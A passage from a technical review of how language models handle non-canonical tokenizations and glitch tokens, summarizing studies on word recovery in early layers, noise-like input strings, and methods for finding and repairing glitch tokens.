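On average, all three models kept more of their score on free-form answers than on multiple choice. Zheng and colleagues suggest this is because the models write their answers in canonical tokens even when the question uses non-canonical ones, so they have more familiar text to work from as the answer grows.

### Tasks on which an odd split helps

A canonical token hides its letters from the model, so a finer split could be an advantage when spelling matters. Zheng and colleagues built four tasks to test this with Llama-3.1-8B, and accuracy rose on all of them without any further training:

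| Task | Alternative split | Canonical | Alternative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count a letter in a word | Characters | 66.5 | 73.5 |
| Find words whose initials form a given acronym | Characters | 49.7 | 57.4 |
| Choose the right description of a piece of code | Characters | 68.6 | 82.9 |
| Add or subtract ten-digit numbers | Groups of three digits from the right | 36.5 | 70.2 |

The arithmetic result has a simple explanation. Llama's tokenizer groups digits from the left, so 8492079913 becomes `849`, `207`, `991`, `3`. Grouping from the right gives `8`, `492`, `079`, `913`, which is how people write large numbers, with each token a count of billions, millions, thousands or units. It is less clear why characters help so much with code.

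These gains are stronger evidence that models recover meaning than a small drop in quiz scores is. A model that treated the unfamiliar sequence as noise could still answer some questions from the few words it recognized, but it wouldn't get better at counting letters. However, the researchers chose tasks where they expected odd splits to help, so the results don't suggest that such splits help in general.

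### Base models can read what they cannot answer

Instruction-tuned models start as base models, which have learned only to continue text. Zheng and colleagues compared the stages of training in two model families by giving the models requests split into single characters and measuring the share of words in their responses that appeared on a list of 10,000 common English words. For the base models, that share was at most 32 percent. When asked for a recipe for canjeero, a Somali flatbread, one base model began with "I aam glade tio hear" and soon started repeating itself. Most of the improvement came with supervised fine-tuning, the stage in which a model trains on example requests and answers.

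Two further tests with Llama-3.1-8B suggest that base models can nonetheless read the input. When asked to repeat a word and correct any typos, the base model succeeded on 90.8 percent of words given in characters, and the instruction-tuned model on 92.0 percent. The second test paired a correctly spelled word in characters with a misspelled word in normal tokens and asked which was misspelled. The base model was right 48.2 percent of the time and the tuned model 55.8 percent, close to the 50 percent expected from guessing.

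So both models recover the word, but neither distinguishes an odd split from a typo. A base model continues text in the style of what came before, so it seems to treat the request as full of typos and produce more of them. The base model decodes the input, but the input still disrupts its answer.

The researchers then varied the fine-tuning of a small Llama model to see which part of it solves the problem. With the usual markers between request and answer, 79 percent of the words in the model's output were on the list. Plain "Question" and "Answer" labels also worked, but without any separation the share fell to 7 percent. Markers alone were not enough, since the share was 18 percent when the training data consisted of answers cut in two, with the first part used as the request. The model apparently needs to learn that its answer is a separate turn that need not match the style of the request.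 Fine-tuning may therefore add little to the model's ability to read the input, at least for single common words, which were all that the repetition test covered.

### How early layers assemble words

Most of the evidence suggests that a model turns letters back into words and then proceeds as usual, rather than working with letters all the way through. Researchers call this detokenization. In *From Tokens to Words*, Kaplan, Oren and colleagues (2024) split single-token words at random, for instance "cats" into `ca` and `ts`. At each layer of Llama 2 7B, they found the row of the embedding matrix closest to the vector at the last piece. By layer 15, the closest row was that of the original word in more than 80 percent of cases, and 93.2 percent of the words were matched in at least one layer. When they used typos instead of clean splits, the match rate peaked at about 40 percent.

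Words that always take several tokens have no row of their own to compare with. For these, Kaplan and colleagues took the vector at the word's last token, put it into a new prompt as if it were a single token, and asked the model to repeat the word. With vectors from the best layers, the model wrote out the full word 64 percent of the time, although it had never received such a vector as input. For 22.6 percent of the words, it failed with the vectors from every layer.

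A word can be found in a vector without the model using it, so the researchers also switched off parts of the model. Each layer has a feed-forward block, which reworks the vector at each position separately. For each word, they identified the blocks whose output resembled the whole word, about 5 percent of layers, and switched off those outputs. The share of split words that could be found whole in the vector fell from 85 to 18 percent. They then asked the model for the capitals of countries whose names they had split in two. It got 88 percent right with nothing switched off, 74 percent with the same number of random outputs switched off, and 41 percent without the outputs that carried the country's name.

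Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Word Recovery in Large Language Models Enables Character-Level Tokenization Robustness*, extended this to input in characters. They counted a canonical token as recovered if it was among the five closest matches at any position in a layer. To test whether the recovered word matters, they removed its direction from the vectors at the positions of its letters:

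$$h \leftarrow h - \langle h, w_t\rangle\, w_t,$$

where $h$ is the vector at one letter and $w_t$ the unembedding row of the word. Doing this from the early layers onwards reduced accuracy substantially, while starting in later layers did little harm, presumably because the model had already used the word.

They also blocked attention among the letters of a word, which again had the greatest effect in early layers. With the question about France written in characters, the model gave "Paris" a probability of 0.9998. When they blocked attention among the six letters of "France" only, "Paris" fell to 0.18, just ahead of "Rome" at 0.17 and "Berlin" at 0.12. The model still answered with major cities, most of them capitals, so it had recovered the meaning of the question except for the country.

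However, the number of words a model recovers is a poor predictor of how well it handles unfamiliar input. On ARC-Easy, Llama-3.2-3B recovered 70 percent of the tokens at its best layer but lost 35.8 points when given characters, while Qwen2.5-7B recovered 54 percent and lost 2.3. Early recovery seems to matter more. Llama recovered only about a quarter of the tokens in its early layers, and removing those caused most of the damage to its performance. Yang and colleagues found that stronger early recovery was associated with a smaller loss within a model family, but no design feature they examined explained the differences between families.

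Busigin and Pinter (2026), in *Inside the LLM Word Factory*, studied how models combine pieces into words by pairing splits that share a piece, where the model recovers one word but not the other. In Llama 2 7B, `po` + `or` ends up close to the vector for "poor", while `err` + `or` fails to reach "error". In the second of the model's 32 layers, they copied the attention output at the last piece from the successful run into the failed one. Over thousands of such pairs, this change closed 53 percent of the gap between the failed result and the other run's word. In pairs that share the first piece and differ in the last, copying the attention output made almost no difference, but copying the output of the same layer's feed-forward block closed 53 percent of the gap. Attention therefore brings in a signal from the earlier piece, and the feed-forward block combines it with the current piece. Attention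 and the feed-forward block played these same roles in all twelve models they tested. Words split into six pieces needed only a few more layers than words split into two.

Kaplan and colleagues describe the feed-forward step as looking up a word in an inner lexicon. Busigin and Pinter doubt this, because when they gradually strengthened or weakened the feed-forward output, the result changed smoothly instead of switching between found and not found. The difference matters for words that weren't in the training data, since a lexicon has a limited number of entries, while a smooth computation could still give a useful vector for a new combination of tokens. But Busigin and Pinter studied only single-token words, so the question remains open.

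Llama 2 can misread a split even when both pieces are familiar. It handles "advanced" well as `_ad` + `vanced`. But when the word is split as `_advance` + `d`, which looks easier to a human reader, the model predicts continuations such as "raft" and "iet", as if the final `d` began "draft" or "diet".

### Strings that look like noise

Duan, Zhao and colleagues (2025) took the case for recovery further by changing the text itself. In *Unnatural Languages Are Not Bugs but Features for LLMs*, they used an automatic search to turn ordinary sentences into strings that look like garbage but that models can translate back. A sentence about the share price of a company called GoldMine became a string containing `baaelkrie@nuier priceungeureau got sich last`.

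The researchers then gave models such strings as background, followed by a question in plain English. One set of questions concerned invented companies and people, so the models couldn't answer from memory. The other had 100 easy mathematics problems. As a control, they shuffled the words of the original and added special characters. The averages below are for five models that took no part in the search, including GPT-4o:

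| Background text | Invented facts | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary English | 98% | 88% |
| Noise-like string | 80% | 54% |
| Shuffled words with special characters | 54% | 27% |

The models thus kept about 82 percent of their normal accuracy on the invented facts and 61 percent on the mathematics. (The university's own summary, NUS Computing's *How AI Models Learn to Read* (2025), wrongly gives the latter figure as the accuracy itself.)

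However, at least some of these strings contain recognizable words. One of the summary's examples includes "starfish", "arms" and "collected", even though the summary describes the strings as having no recognizable words. Duan and colleagues found that the words kept from the original had the most influence on the model, and that excluding such words from the search made the results much worse. But keywords can't fully explain the results, because the shuffled text also contains them and the models did far worse with it. The search must add something that helps the models work out how the words belong together.

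The question also helps the model recover the meaning. As the model read the question, especially the words related to the content, its internal vectors for a string moved closer to those for the original sentence. The string may therefore have no fixed meaning for the model by itself, and a different question could lead to a different reading.

Duan and colleagues also trained models on such strings. They fine-tuned three base models on 1,000 pairs of requests and answers, replacing the requests with noise-like versions and leaving the answers in plain English. A judge preferred these models' answers to those of models trained on the plain requests 47 to 52 percent of the time. But a model can learn a lot from good answers alone. On a broad set of tests, Gemma-2-9B scored 60.5 percent after training with either kind of request and 58.2 percent after training with no requests. The noise-like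 requests made a clearer difference in Llama-3-70B, which scored 74.8 percent with them, 76.0 percent with plain requests and 63.1 percent with none.

### How far the ability reaches

Zheng and colleagues found that accuracy generally falls as splits become finer. Wolf, Kudriashov and Vaintrob (2026), in *Retokenization Reveals the Gap Between Semantics and Behavior*, split one token in two at a time, at each of 526 possible places in twenty sentences, and measured how each split changed the probability that OLMo-2-7B gave to a fixed continuation. The median split lowered the probability by about 10 percent, and 39 percent of splits raised it. The worst split made the continuation more than 50 times less likely.

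They then added up to twenty splits per sentence. The harm grew in every sentence, but at very different rates. The choice of sentence accounted for more of the variation than the choice of splits. A benchmark average can therefore hide a few prompts where a small change in tokens does serious damage.

A model's internal computation changes even when it understands the input. *Emergent retokenization symmetry in large language models* (2026) reports that models usually still understand programming problems whose text has been re-split into different tokens, but the new split can lead them to solve a problem with a different algorithm.

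Small models handle character-level input worse. Yang and colleagues report that it lowered Qwen2.5's score on ARC-Easy by 24.5 points at 1.5 billion parameters, 6.7 at 3 billion and 2.3 at 7 billion. Gemma 2 lost 33.7 points at 2 billion parameters and 3.5 at 9 billion. Size doesn't guarantee robustness, though, since Mistral-7B fell from 83.5 to 25.1 percent, the level of guessing. All these models are small by current standards, and the trend suggests that larger ones cope better, but it doesn't show how sensitive they remain.

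Most of this evidence is in English. *Language Models are not Equally Robust to Non-Canonical Tokenization across Languages* covers 27 languages and six tasks. On average, random splits lowered Llama-3.1-8B's score by 24 percent, Qwen3-8B's by 11 percent and Gemma-3-12B's by 10 percent. Splitting the text into characters lowered their scores by 41, 16 and 21 percent, respectively. Longer input can't be the only reason, because the losses mostly remained when the researchers used alternative splits with nearly the same number of tokens as the canonical one. In that test, accuracy on science questions fell from 88.0 to 87.9 percent in English but from 78.9 to 71.1 percent in Hungarian.

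Differences across languages suggest that practice with fragments doesn't fully explain how models handle unfamiliar splits. Languages whose words normally take more tokens should give a model more practice at assembling pieces, yet the researchers found that models were more sensitive to new splits in these languages. These languages also tend to have less training text, which may outweigh the extra practice, but the study did not separate the two effects.

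The paper also fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on English questions split into tokens in many different ways. In the best version, accuracy across all languages rose from 66.0 to 69.2 percent with characters, but it rose by about as much with canonical tokens, from 78.3 to 81.8 percent. The relative loss from using characters fell only from 16.0 to 15.5 percent. The training mostly made the model better at the task and did little to reduce its dependence on its tokenizer.

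### Why untrained vectors are a separate case

None of these results shows that a model can read a token it never saw in training. When Yang and colleagues spelled "France" character by character, they gave the model six familiar tokens in a new sequence. Random splits may occasionally include a poorly trained token such as `entucky`, but the other pieces and the surrounding text still give the model plenty of information. Much of the effect of the noise-like strings also comes from ordinary words.

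The mechanism leads to the same conclusion, because early layers assemble a word from several informative vectors, and an untrained token supplies only one uninformative vector. The case for recovery therefore covers characters spelled in common byte tokens, and perhaps shifted characters, but not `_SolidGoldMagikarp` as a single token in a model that never trained on it. If the name is split into familiar pieces, a model may well be able to read it.

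## What models do when given a glitch token

Rumbelow and Watkins (2023), who made `_SolidGoldMagikarp` famous, found it by accident. In January 2023 they sorted the 50,257 token vectors of GPT-2 and GPT-J into clusters and looked up the token closest to each cluster's centre to see what the cluster was about. Most clusters made sense, but the same few tokens kept turning up at the centres with no connection to the topic, among them `_SolidGoldMagikarp`, `_TheNitromeFan` and `cloneembedreportprint`. These tokens lay close to the average of all the vectors in the smallest GPT-2 and in GPT-J, but unusually far from it in GPT-2 XL, the largest version of GPT-2.

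The two researchers learned little from a web search, so they asked ChatGPT about the strings, but it couldn't even repeat them. It reliably returned `_SolidGoldMagikarp` as "distribute", `_TheNitromeFan` as "182" and `_guiActiveUn` as "reception". They then wrote twelve versions of the request "Please can you repeat back the string" and tried them on an early GPT-3 model that OpenAI had fine-tuned to follow instructions.

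That model's replies were stranger. It answered some tokens evasively, with replies such as "I can't hear you" or "You are not authorized to access this information". It answered others with an insult ("You're a jerk") or an unrelated word spelled out letter by letter, such as "C-A-T-S" for `_strutConnector`. About 15 percent of the replies contained `_newcom`, a piece of "newcomer" that the model can repeat without trouble. The researchers had set the model to always choose the most likely token, which should produce the same reply to the same prompt, yet the replies often changed between runs. They guessed that several continuations had almost equal scores, so tiny rounding errors changed which one the model chose.

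Some of these outputs resembled the token in spelling or meaning. GPT-3 repeated `_TPPStreamerBot` as "TPP practition", and `_InstoreAndOnline` as "Institute" or "Instruction". When asked to repeat `龍喚士`, which means roughly "dragon caller", it sometimes answered with "Dragonbound", itself a glitch token. An untrained token's vector does not depend on what the token spells, so a model that had never trained on these tokens could match their spelling or meaning only by chance. One or two matches could be luck, but together they suggest that GPT-3 had seen at least some of these tokens a few times in training, which would make those tokens under-trained rather than untrained.

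Rumbelow and Watkins also tested whether GPT-2 and GPT-J could repeat glitch tokens, using nonsense strings as a control. These models had no training in following instructions, so the researchers showed them a few examples of repetition and then the string to repeat. GPT-J repeated 17 of 85 glitch tokens, the smallest GPT-2 repeated 18, and GPT-2 XL repeated 43. Of 100 nonsense strings of letters and digits, GPT-J repeated all of them, and the two GPT-2 models repeated 89 and 94. The nonsense strings were also new to the models, but the tokenizer splits them into familiar pieces. The failures on glitch tokens were therefore caused by the tokens themselves rather than by unfamiliar text.

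### Sorting the wrong answers

Rumbelow and Watkins called 133 of the 374 tokens that gave ChatGPT trouble "truly weird" and the other 241 "merely confused". The second group is mostly word fragments such as `ignty`, which ChatGPT repeated as "sovereignty". Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) classified errors more systematically in *Glitch Tokens in Large Language Models*. They asked seven models, including GPT-4 and two versions of Llama 2, to repeat each token in their vocabularies, spell it with hyphens and give its length. They counted a token as a glitch token if the model failed any of the three tasks. They found 7,895 in all and sorted the wrong answers by hand. The table pairs each of their labels with the outcome from the first section that seems to fit it best. The ranges show the lowest and highest share among the seven models.

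| Label | Example | Share of failed repetitions | Share of failed spellings | Nearest outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random characters | GPT-4 repeats `]!=` as `]=!=` | 30–80% | 8–47% | Misread |
| Question repetition | GPT-4, given `ContainerGap`, replies that the question contains no string | 16–28% | 18–35% | Ignored or misread |
| Spelling mistake | Llama 2 13B repeats the German word `wurden` as "werden" | 2–27% | 26–47% | Misread |
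| Hallucinatory completion | GPT-3.5 repeats `_davidjl` as "justice" | 1–16% | 3–18% | Misread |
| Incapability | GPT-4 refuses to repeat an offensive word | 0–1% | 0–3% | Decoded |

(A wrong length always counts as a hallucinatory completion, because a wrong number fits no other label.)

Some of these failures have little to do with rare tokens. GPT-4 refused to repeat the offensive word, so it almost certainly recognized it. "Random characters" covers tokens without any letters, mostly punctuation from program code. These make up 48 percent of GPT-4's glitch tokens but only 5 percent of Llama 2 7B's, so the shares depend heavily on what is in the vocabulary. Chance errors probably play a part too, since the two Llama 2 models use the same tokenizer but have only about a third of their glitch tokens in common.

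The table does not include disruption, partly because a model that only has to repeat a string has few chances to make further errors, but there are signs of it. Li and colleagues found that replies to glitch tokens averaged 199 tokens, compared with 59 for ordinary tokens. In tests of OpenAI's models older than GPT-4o, Land and Bartolo saw some replies break down into endless repetition. In other cases the model gave a wrong string and then could not tell it apart from the one in the question, which looks more like a stable misreading. A token in GPT-4o's newer vocabulary appeared to make that model end its answer immediately.

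### Fragments in DeepSeek and newer models

*Anomalous Tokens in DeepSeek-V3 and r1*, a blog post from January 2025, applied the repetition test to two models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. As Willison (2025) describes it in a note with the same title, the prompt told the model to repeat the requested string and nothing else. The simplest group of failures in *Anomalous Tokens in DeepSeek-V3 and r1* again consists of fragments:

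```
CHANTABILITY    →  MERCHANTABILITY
VERTISEMENT     →  ADVERTISEMENT
reeNode         →  TreeNode
eredWriter      →  BufferedWriter, WriterWriter, Writer
dfunding        →  Funding, Fundraising
```

These misreadings are sensible. If `CHANTABILITY` occurs only as the end of "MERCHANTABILITY", everything the model learned about the token comes from texts about merchantability, and the model has had almost no practice writing the fragment without its beginning. The token may therefore have the meaning of the longer word and still fail the test.

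Other failures have no such explanation. The models sometimes treated `_Nameeee` as an emoji and sometimes as a mathematical expression. The leading space matters because a string can be a different token with the space than without it. *Anomalous Tokens in DeepSeek-V3 and r1* warns that DeepSeek's own chat page strips such spaces, so someone who types the string there may be testing an ordinary sequence of tokens.

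Newer models still misread tokens in similar ways. *GlitchPatch* (Tang, Qi and colleagues, 2026) tested ten open models, including Qwen3.8 and Gemma 4. In its opening example, a model asked about "fort awesome" correctly describes a library of icons. Without the space, `fortawesome` is a single token, and the model picks up only part of the name and invents a game about building forts.

The researchers also tested 2,000 glitch tokens from each of five models in more realistic tasks. The models gave a relevant answer to 43.7 percent of questions about something whose name contained the token, copied 39.5 percent of sentences exactly, and used 52.6 percent of the names correctly in code. For 70.7 percent of the tokens, the model failed at least one task. The copying result is the clearest evidence that the tokens themselves cause failures, because a model can also fail a question when it knows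 nothing about the thing named.

### Why counts range from 0.1 to 19.5 percent

Land and Bartolo typically confirmed 0.1 to 1 percent of a model's vocabulary as under-trained, while Tang and colleagues labeled between 11.86 percent (Qwen3.8-27B) and 19.50 percent (Mistral-7B) as glitch tokens. Differences between the models can't explain most of this gap. Land and Bartolo confirmed 556 tokens in Llama 3 8B. Tang and colleagues counted 22,026, about 40 times as many, in Llama 3.1 8B, whose vocabulary is the same size.

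Tang and colleagues use the same three tasks as Li and colleagues: repeating a token, spelling it and counting its characters. A single failure is enough to make it a glitch token. Their counts allow the rate to be worked out under narrower definitions as well:

| Model | Fails repetition | Fails repetition or spelling | Fails any task | Share of glitch tokens that fail only counting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
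| Qwen3.8-27B | 6.8% | 9.5% | 11.9% | 19.5% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 7.8% | 10.5% | 12.4% | 15.1% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 8.3% | 11.3% | 13.8% | 18.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 9.1% | 12.9% | 17.2% | 24.7% |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 9.0% | 13.4% | 18.4% | 27.2% |
| Mistral-7B | 9.6% | 13.8% | 19.5% | 29.5% |

Across all ten models, counting is the only task the model fails for 15 to 29 percent of the glitch tokens. There is little reason to think these tokens were rare in training. A model has to learn a token's spelling indirectly, and predicting ordinary text seldom depends on how many characters a word has, so a token can occur millions of times without the model learning its length.

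Models can fail the spelling task on common words for the same reason. In the tests by Li and colleagues, Vicuna spelled `doesn`, the first part of "doesn't", as "h-y-p-e-r-i-o-n", and GPT-3.5 misspelled "hierarchy". Their frequency counts confirm that many glitch tokens are not rare. In three collections of instructions and conversations, glitch tokens made up 2 to 3 percent of the text on average. GPT-4's glitch tokens occurred 10.9 million times in the largest collection. The study covered 7,895 tokens, so each of GPT-4's glitch tokens occurred more than 1,300 times on average, though a few very common tokens probably account for most of the occurrences.

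Tang and colleagues defend the counting task by arguing that because at least 80 percent of each vocabulary passes it, the failures must have more to do with particular tokens than with a general inability to count. But a model that counts short strings well and long ones badly would produce the same result. Showing that training matters would require comparing the failing tokens with others of the same length.

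Dropping the tasks that involve letters still leaves 7 to 10 percent of the vocabulary classed as glitch tokens, far more than Land and Bartolo found. Most of the remaining difference probably comes from what counts as a failed repetition. If a model gives the right token a probability of 5 percent and a wrong one 60 percent, Tang and colleagues would record a failure, because the model's most likely answer is wrong. Land and Bartolo would record a pass, because they count a failure only when the right token's probability stays below 1 percent in all three prompts. They chose this limit to catch the most reliable cases, and they acknowledge that tokens which pass can still cause errors. They also note that models often return a token without its leading space. Tang and colleagues require an exact match, so they may count some of these answers as failures.

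The two studies also test different parts of the vocabulary. Land and Bartolo test only the 2 percent of tokens whose vectors seem least trained, and leave out incomplete characters and tokens that the tokenizer never produces. Tang and colleagues test every entry. How much this matters depends on the model. In OLMo, the least-trained 2 percent contained the great majority of the failures. But in Qwen1.5 32B, 2,450 of the 2,966 candidates failed, so many tokens outside the 2 percent would probably have failed too.

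Both rates are valid, but they measure different things. The lower rate estimates the share of tokens a model can hardly produce at all, and the higher rate estimates the share it makes some mistake with. The lower rate is more relevant to whether rare tokens carry meaning.

### Searching for uncertainty

Another way to find glitch tokens is to look at how uncertain the model is when it has to repeat them. Wu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *GlitchMiner*, use entropy, a standard measure of how widely a probability is spread. They ask the model to repeat a token $t$, begin the answer for it, and stop just before the token should appear. If $P(v \mid t)$ is the probability of continuing with token $v$, the entropy is

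$$H(t) = -\sum_v P(v \mid t)\,\log P(v \mid t).$$

The entropy of the model's next-token prediction, measured in nats, is zero if the model is certain of the next token and about 6.9 if it divides its probability evenly among 1,000 tokens. An ordinary token should give an entropy close to zero in this test, because the correct continuation is obvious.

Computing the entropy of every token would take as many runs of the model as there are tokens, so the method estimates it. It starts from one token $t_0$ with embedding $e_{t_0}$ and calculates how the entropy would change if that vector moved slightly in any direction. For a nearby token with embedding $e_t$, this gives the estimate

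$$\hat H(t) = H(t_0) + \nabla H(t_0)\cdot(e_t - e_{t_0}).$$

The formula is reliable only over short distances, so the search is limited to the 32 nearest untried tokens. It tests the eight with the highest estimated entropy and continues from the one with the highest measured entropy. A token counts as a glitch token only if the model fails to repeat it in response to each of three differently worded prompts.

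In a 2024 version of the study, Wu and colleagues compared their search method with Land and Bartolo's ranking on ten models. Among the first 2,000 tokens tried, the search found an average of 980 glitch tokens, compared with 886 for the older ranking. The difference was largest in Llama 2 7B, where the search found 532 and the ranking found 186, which means that many of the tokens this model cannot repeat do not look under-trained in its weights. In Qwen2.5 7B, both methods found more than 1,800, and the older ranking did slightly better.

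Glitch tokens also had higher entropy than ordinary ones in every model tested. This fits the replies Rumbelow and Watkins saw, which varied even at a setting that should have made them repeatable. But the search favours tokens that leave the model unsure. If a model confidently reads one token as another, as ChatGPT did with "distribute", the entropy may be low and the search may miss the token.

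### Well-trained tokens that fail in pairs

A model can fail to repeat a string that contains no under-trained tokens. In *Improbable Bigrams Expose Vulnerabilities of Incomplete Tokens in Byte-Level Tokenizers*, Jang, Lee and colleagues (2024) studied tokens that contain only part of a character, which occur in byte-level vocabularies. Llama 3.1 has 1,224 of them.

One of their examples is the meaningless string サーミ能. The character ミ in the middle has the bytes E3 83 9F, and the tokenizer cuts it in two:

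```
Normal split:        サー + E3 83  |  9F + 能
Alternative split:   サー  |  ミ  |  能
```

The researchers built up to 100 such pairs for each of five models. Each pair mixed scripts, so it had probably never occurred in training. They used only incomplete tokens from the better-trained half of the vocabulary, according to Land and Bartolo's measures. For comparison, they also paired complete tokens with about the same amount of training. The table shows how often the models failed to repeat the string in all three prompts.

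| Model | Pairs of complete tokens | Pairs of incomplete tokens | Same text, split between characters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0% | 43% | 3% |
| EXAONE 3.0 7.8B | 26% | 79% | 52% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 2% | 38% | 14% |
| Mistral Nemo | 0% | 73% | 1% |
| Command R | 9% | 56% | 57% |

In Llama 3.1, the alternative split removed 93 percent of the failures, even though the tokenizer would never produce that split and it gives the model more tokens to remember. If unfamiliarity alone caused the errors, the alternative split should have done worse. The errors seem to come from tokens that begin or end in the middle of a character.

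This may be because what these tokens stand for depends on their neighbours. E3 83 can begin any of 64 characters, and 9F can end thousands, most of them unrelated. In training, the model saw such tokens only with the neighbours that occur in real text. Models can assemble familiar tokens in new ways, and they do this well for English words cut into letters, but the ability is limited. It works best when each piece means something by itself, or when the model has been trained on many combinations of the pieces.

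Command R is an exception, since the alternative split did not help it at all. Jang and colleagues suspect that its individual tokens were trained differently because its vocabulary is about twice as large as those of the other models, but they did not test this. EXAONE also failed on a quarter of the pairs of complete tokens, so incomplete characters do not explain all of its failures.

Common words can also trigger strange replies. In July 2026, users found that Claude Opus 5 sometimes answered the words "see the below", followed by a dash, with what looked like another person's conversation. *Opus 5 Glitch Text*, the post that described this, suggests that the model was continuing an unfinished prompt, as a base model would. One reader got the effect about 70 percent of the time. Another failed in more than 30 attempts on Anthropic's website but succeeded through the company's API, and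 a third reported that the website no longer showed it. No token in the phrase is rare, although Tang and colleagues cite *Opus 5 Glitch Text* as evidence that glitch tokens persist in current models. The model seems instead to have failed to distinguish the user's turn from its own.

### Ignored, misread or disrupted?

Testing whether a model ignores a glitch token requires comparing its answers with and without the token, and none of the studies in this section does this. Rumbelow and Watkins, Li and colleagues, Land and Bartolo, Wu and colleagues, and Jang and colleagues all measure whether the model can produce the string. Tang and colleagues compare a glitch token with the same text encoded as other tokens, which tests whether the token does harm but not whether the model ignores it.

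The closest available estimate of how often models ignore a glitch token is Li and colleagues' "question repetition" label, which covers 16 to 28 percent of failed repetitions. Some of these replies, such as GPT-4's statement that the question contains no string, are consistent with the model having received an empty pair of quotation marks. Others merely restate the request, so the true share of ignored tokens could be lower. It could also be higher, because a model that received empty quotation marks might make up a word, and Li and colleagues would have labeled that answer a hallucination.

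ChatGPT's replies from early 2023 are better evidence that the model did not ignore at least a few of the tokens. It consistently answered "distribute" to one, "182" to another and "reception" to a third. If it had ignored all three, the requests would have been identical, and the answers should have been too. GPT-3's frequent use of `_newcom` in reply to many unrelated tokens suggests the opposite. The model may have been unable to tell the tokens apart, or may have been reacting to the lack of any usable string.

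Misreading is therefore the most common outcome in these tests, but the tests make it more likely by requiring an answer about the token itself. In ordinary text, a glitch token is often irrelevant to the task. When Tang and colleagues asked three models about the normal words next to a glitch token, replacing the token with familiar pieces changed accuracy by at most 0.2 points, so the token had hardly affected how the models read the words around it. They also replaced glitch tokens in 489 benchmark questions, and only 7 answers changed between right and wrong. The scores on the other 482 don't show whether the model read the token correctly, misread it harmlessly or ignored it.

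## Whether the fault lies in the token or in the model's knowledge

When a model takes `fortawesome` for a game about building forts but recognizes the icon library once a space splits the name, the fault clearly lies in the single token. For most glitch tokens, it is less clear whether the model doesn't know the string or knows it but can't read the token's vector. Someone who regards rare input as noise would guess the first, while someone who thinks models recover meaning from it would guess the second.

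Several teams have tried to repair glitch tokens, and their repairs can help test whether the fault lies in the token or in the model's knowledge. A repair is more informative if it adds nothing about the string, because whatever the model gets right afterwards must then come from its own knowledge or from the input. The success of a repair that teaches the model the right answers can't show that the model already knew them.

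### Three repairs inside the model

In *GlitchProber*, Zhang, Meng and colleagues (2024) asked the chat version of Llama 2 7B to repeat each of its 32,000 tokens, and the model got 6,425 wrong. They compared these glitch tokens with an equal number of ordinary tokens, looking at the model's attention patterns (how much weight each position gives to earlier ones) and the values inside its feed-forward blocks. The feed-forward values clustered tightly for ordinary tokens but were widely scattered for glitch tokens. The differences were greatest from layer 19 onwards, so the researchers concluded that glitch tokens introduce noise that grows as it passes through the model.

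A model assembles words in its early layers and prepares its answer in the later ones. If it is about to give a wrong or uncertain answer, the later layers will probably look unusual whatever caused the error. The measurements show that the model processes glitch tokens differently, but not whether the cause is a bad token vector or missing knowledge.

To repair the model's handling of glitch tokens, Zhang and colleagues first looked for neurons (single values in the feed-forward blocks) that were active for over 99 percent of ordinary tokens, and for neurons that were active for none. When the model reads a glitch token, their program adds a constant to the values of the first group and divides the values of the second group by another constant. It does this in layers 19 to 28 of Llama 2 because changes closer to the output made the repair less effective.

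The constants are the same for every glitch token in a model, so they carry no information about which string a token represents. Yet the program repaired 50.06 percent of the glitch tokens in five models, and a cruder version with preset constants repaired 36.79 percent. The original vectors of the repaired tokens must therefore have contained enough information to identify their strings.

Probably few of these tokens were rare in training, though. The 6,425 failures are a fifth of Llama 2's vocabulary, whereas Land and Bartolo confirmed only 20 under-trained tokens in a Llama 2 model of the same size. Many of the failures also depend on the prompt. Fan, Li and Li (2026), in *GlitchCleaner*, tested the same chat model with a prompt that already began the answer and counted 4,743 glitch tokens. They excluded only 229 tokens as untestable, so at least 1,450 of the earlier failures disappeared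 under the new prompt, without any repair to the model.

Tang, Qi and colleagues (2026) developed GlitchEdit, which changes a glitch token's embedding row, mainly to prevent unsafe answers in *One Bad Token Spoils the Barrel*. Without any training, it mixes the token's vector with those of 1 to 10 normal neighbours, varying the proportions in steps of a tenth, and keeps a mixture only if the model then behaves correctly. If the original vector contains a weak trace of the string's meaning, a mixture may make that trace easier for the model to use. But an untrained token's neighbours have nothing to do with its spelling, so mixing them in can't supply the missing meaning. In models with tied embeddings, the edit also changes how the model writes the token, which makes a success harder to interpret.

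GlitchCleaner adds a small trainable branch to the feed-forward blocks of later layers. If $W$ is one of the original weight matrices, the repaired model uses

$$W' = W + \lambda\,\frac{\alpha}{r}\,AB,$$

where $A$ and $B$ are thin matrices whose product has rank $r = 4$, and $\alpha$ is a scaling factor, also 4. The switch $\lambda$ is 1 if the prompt contains a known glitch token and 0 otherwise, so other prompts run through the original model. Fan and colleagues trained only the branch, using glitch tokens paired with the correct answers. It repaired an average of 86.88 percent of the glitch tokens in five models.

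The repair works well, but it is weak evidence about what the model already knew, because Fan and colleagues tested the branch on the same tokens they trained it on. In Llama 2 7B, the branch has about 1.2 million parameters, or roughly 250 for each glitch token, which may be enough to store many of the answers. Fan and colleagues regard glitch tokens as essentially untrained, and see this as a reason training on them works. A test on glitch tokens left out of the training would be more informative. If the branch repaired those too, it could not have memorized their spelling, so the information must have been in their vectors.

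### The same text in other tokens

GlitchPatch leaves the model unchanged and changes only the tokens that spell the string. Tang and colleagues first tried a simpler method, deleting the last merge for a glitch token, which should make the tokenizer produce the token's two parts instead. This fixed 36.82 percent of the glitch tokens in Llama 3.1 8B and 40.73 percent in Qwen3.8-27B.

Deleting the merges also damaged ordinary words. In Qwen3.8, the tokenizer builds the normal token `Infrastructure` from the glitch token `rastructure`. Without the merge that creates `rastructure`, it splits "Infrastructure" into three tokens, and the model then fails the tests on that word. In Llama, deleting the merges fixed about 8,100 glitch tokens but broke about 10,300 normal ones, so the share of glitch tokens in the vocabulary rose from 17.17 to 18.91 percent. Deleting further merges to break the glitch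 tokens into smaller parts did still more damage, and no single depth of splitting worked best for both models.

GlitchPatch therefore keeps the tokenizer and prepares a table of replacements, one glitch token at a time:

1. It lists ways to spell the token's bytes with other vocabulary entries. Every piece must have passed the repetition, spelling and counting tests, but the pieces need not come from the token's own merge history. A replacement may add at most eight tokens.
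2. It ranks these splits by how often the model fails on their individual pieces and on each pair of neighbouring pieces, with a small penalty for length. The best eight go on to full testing.
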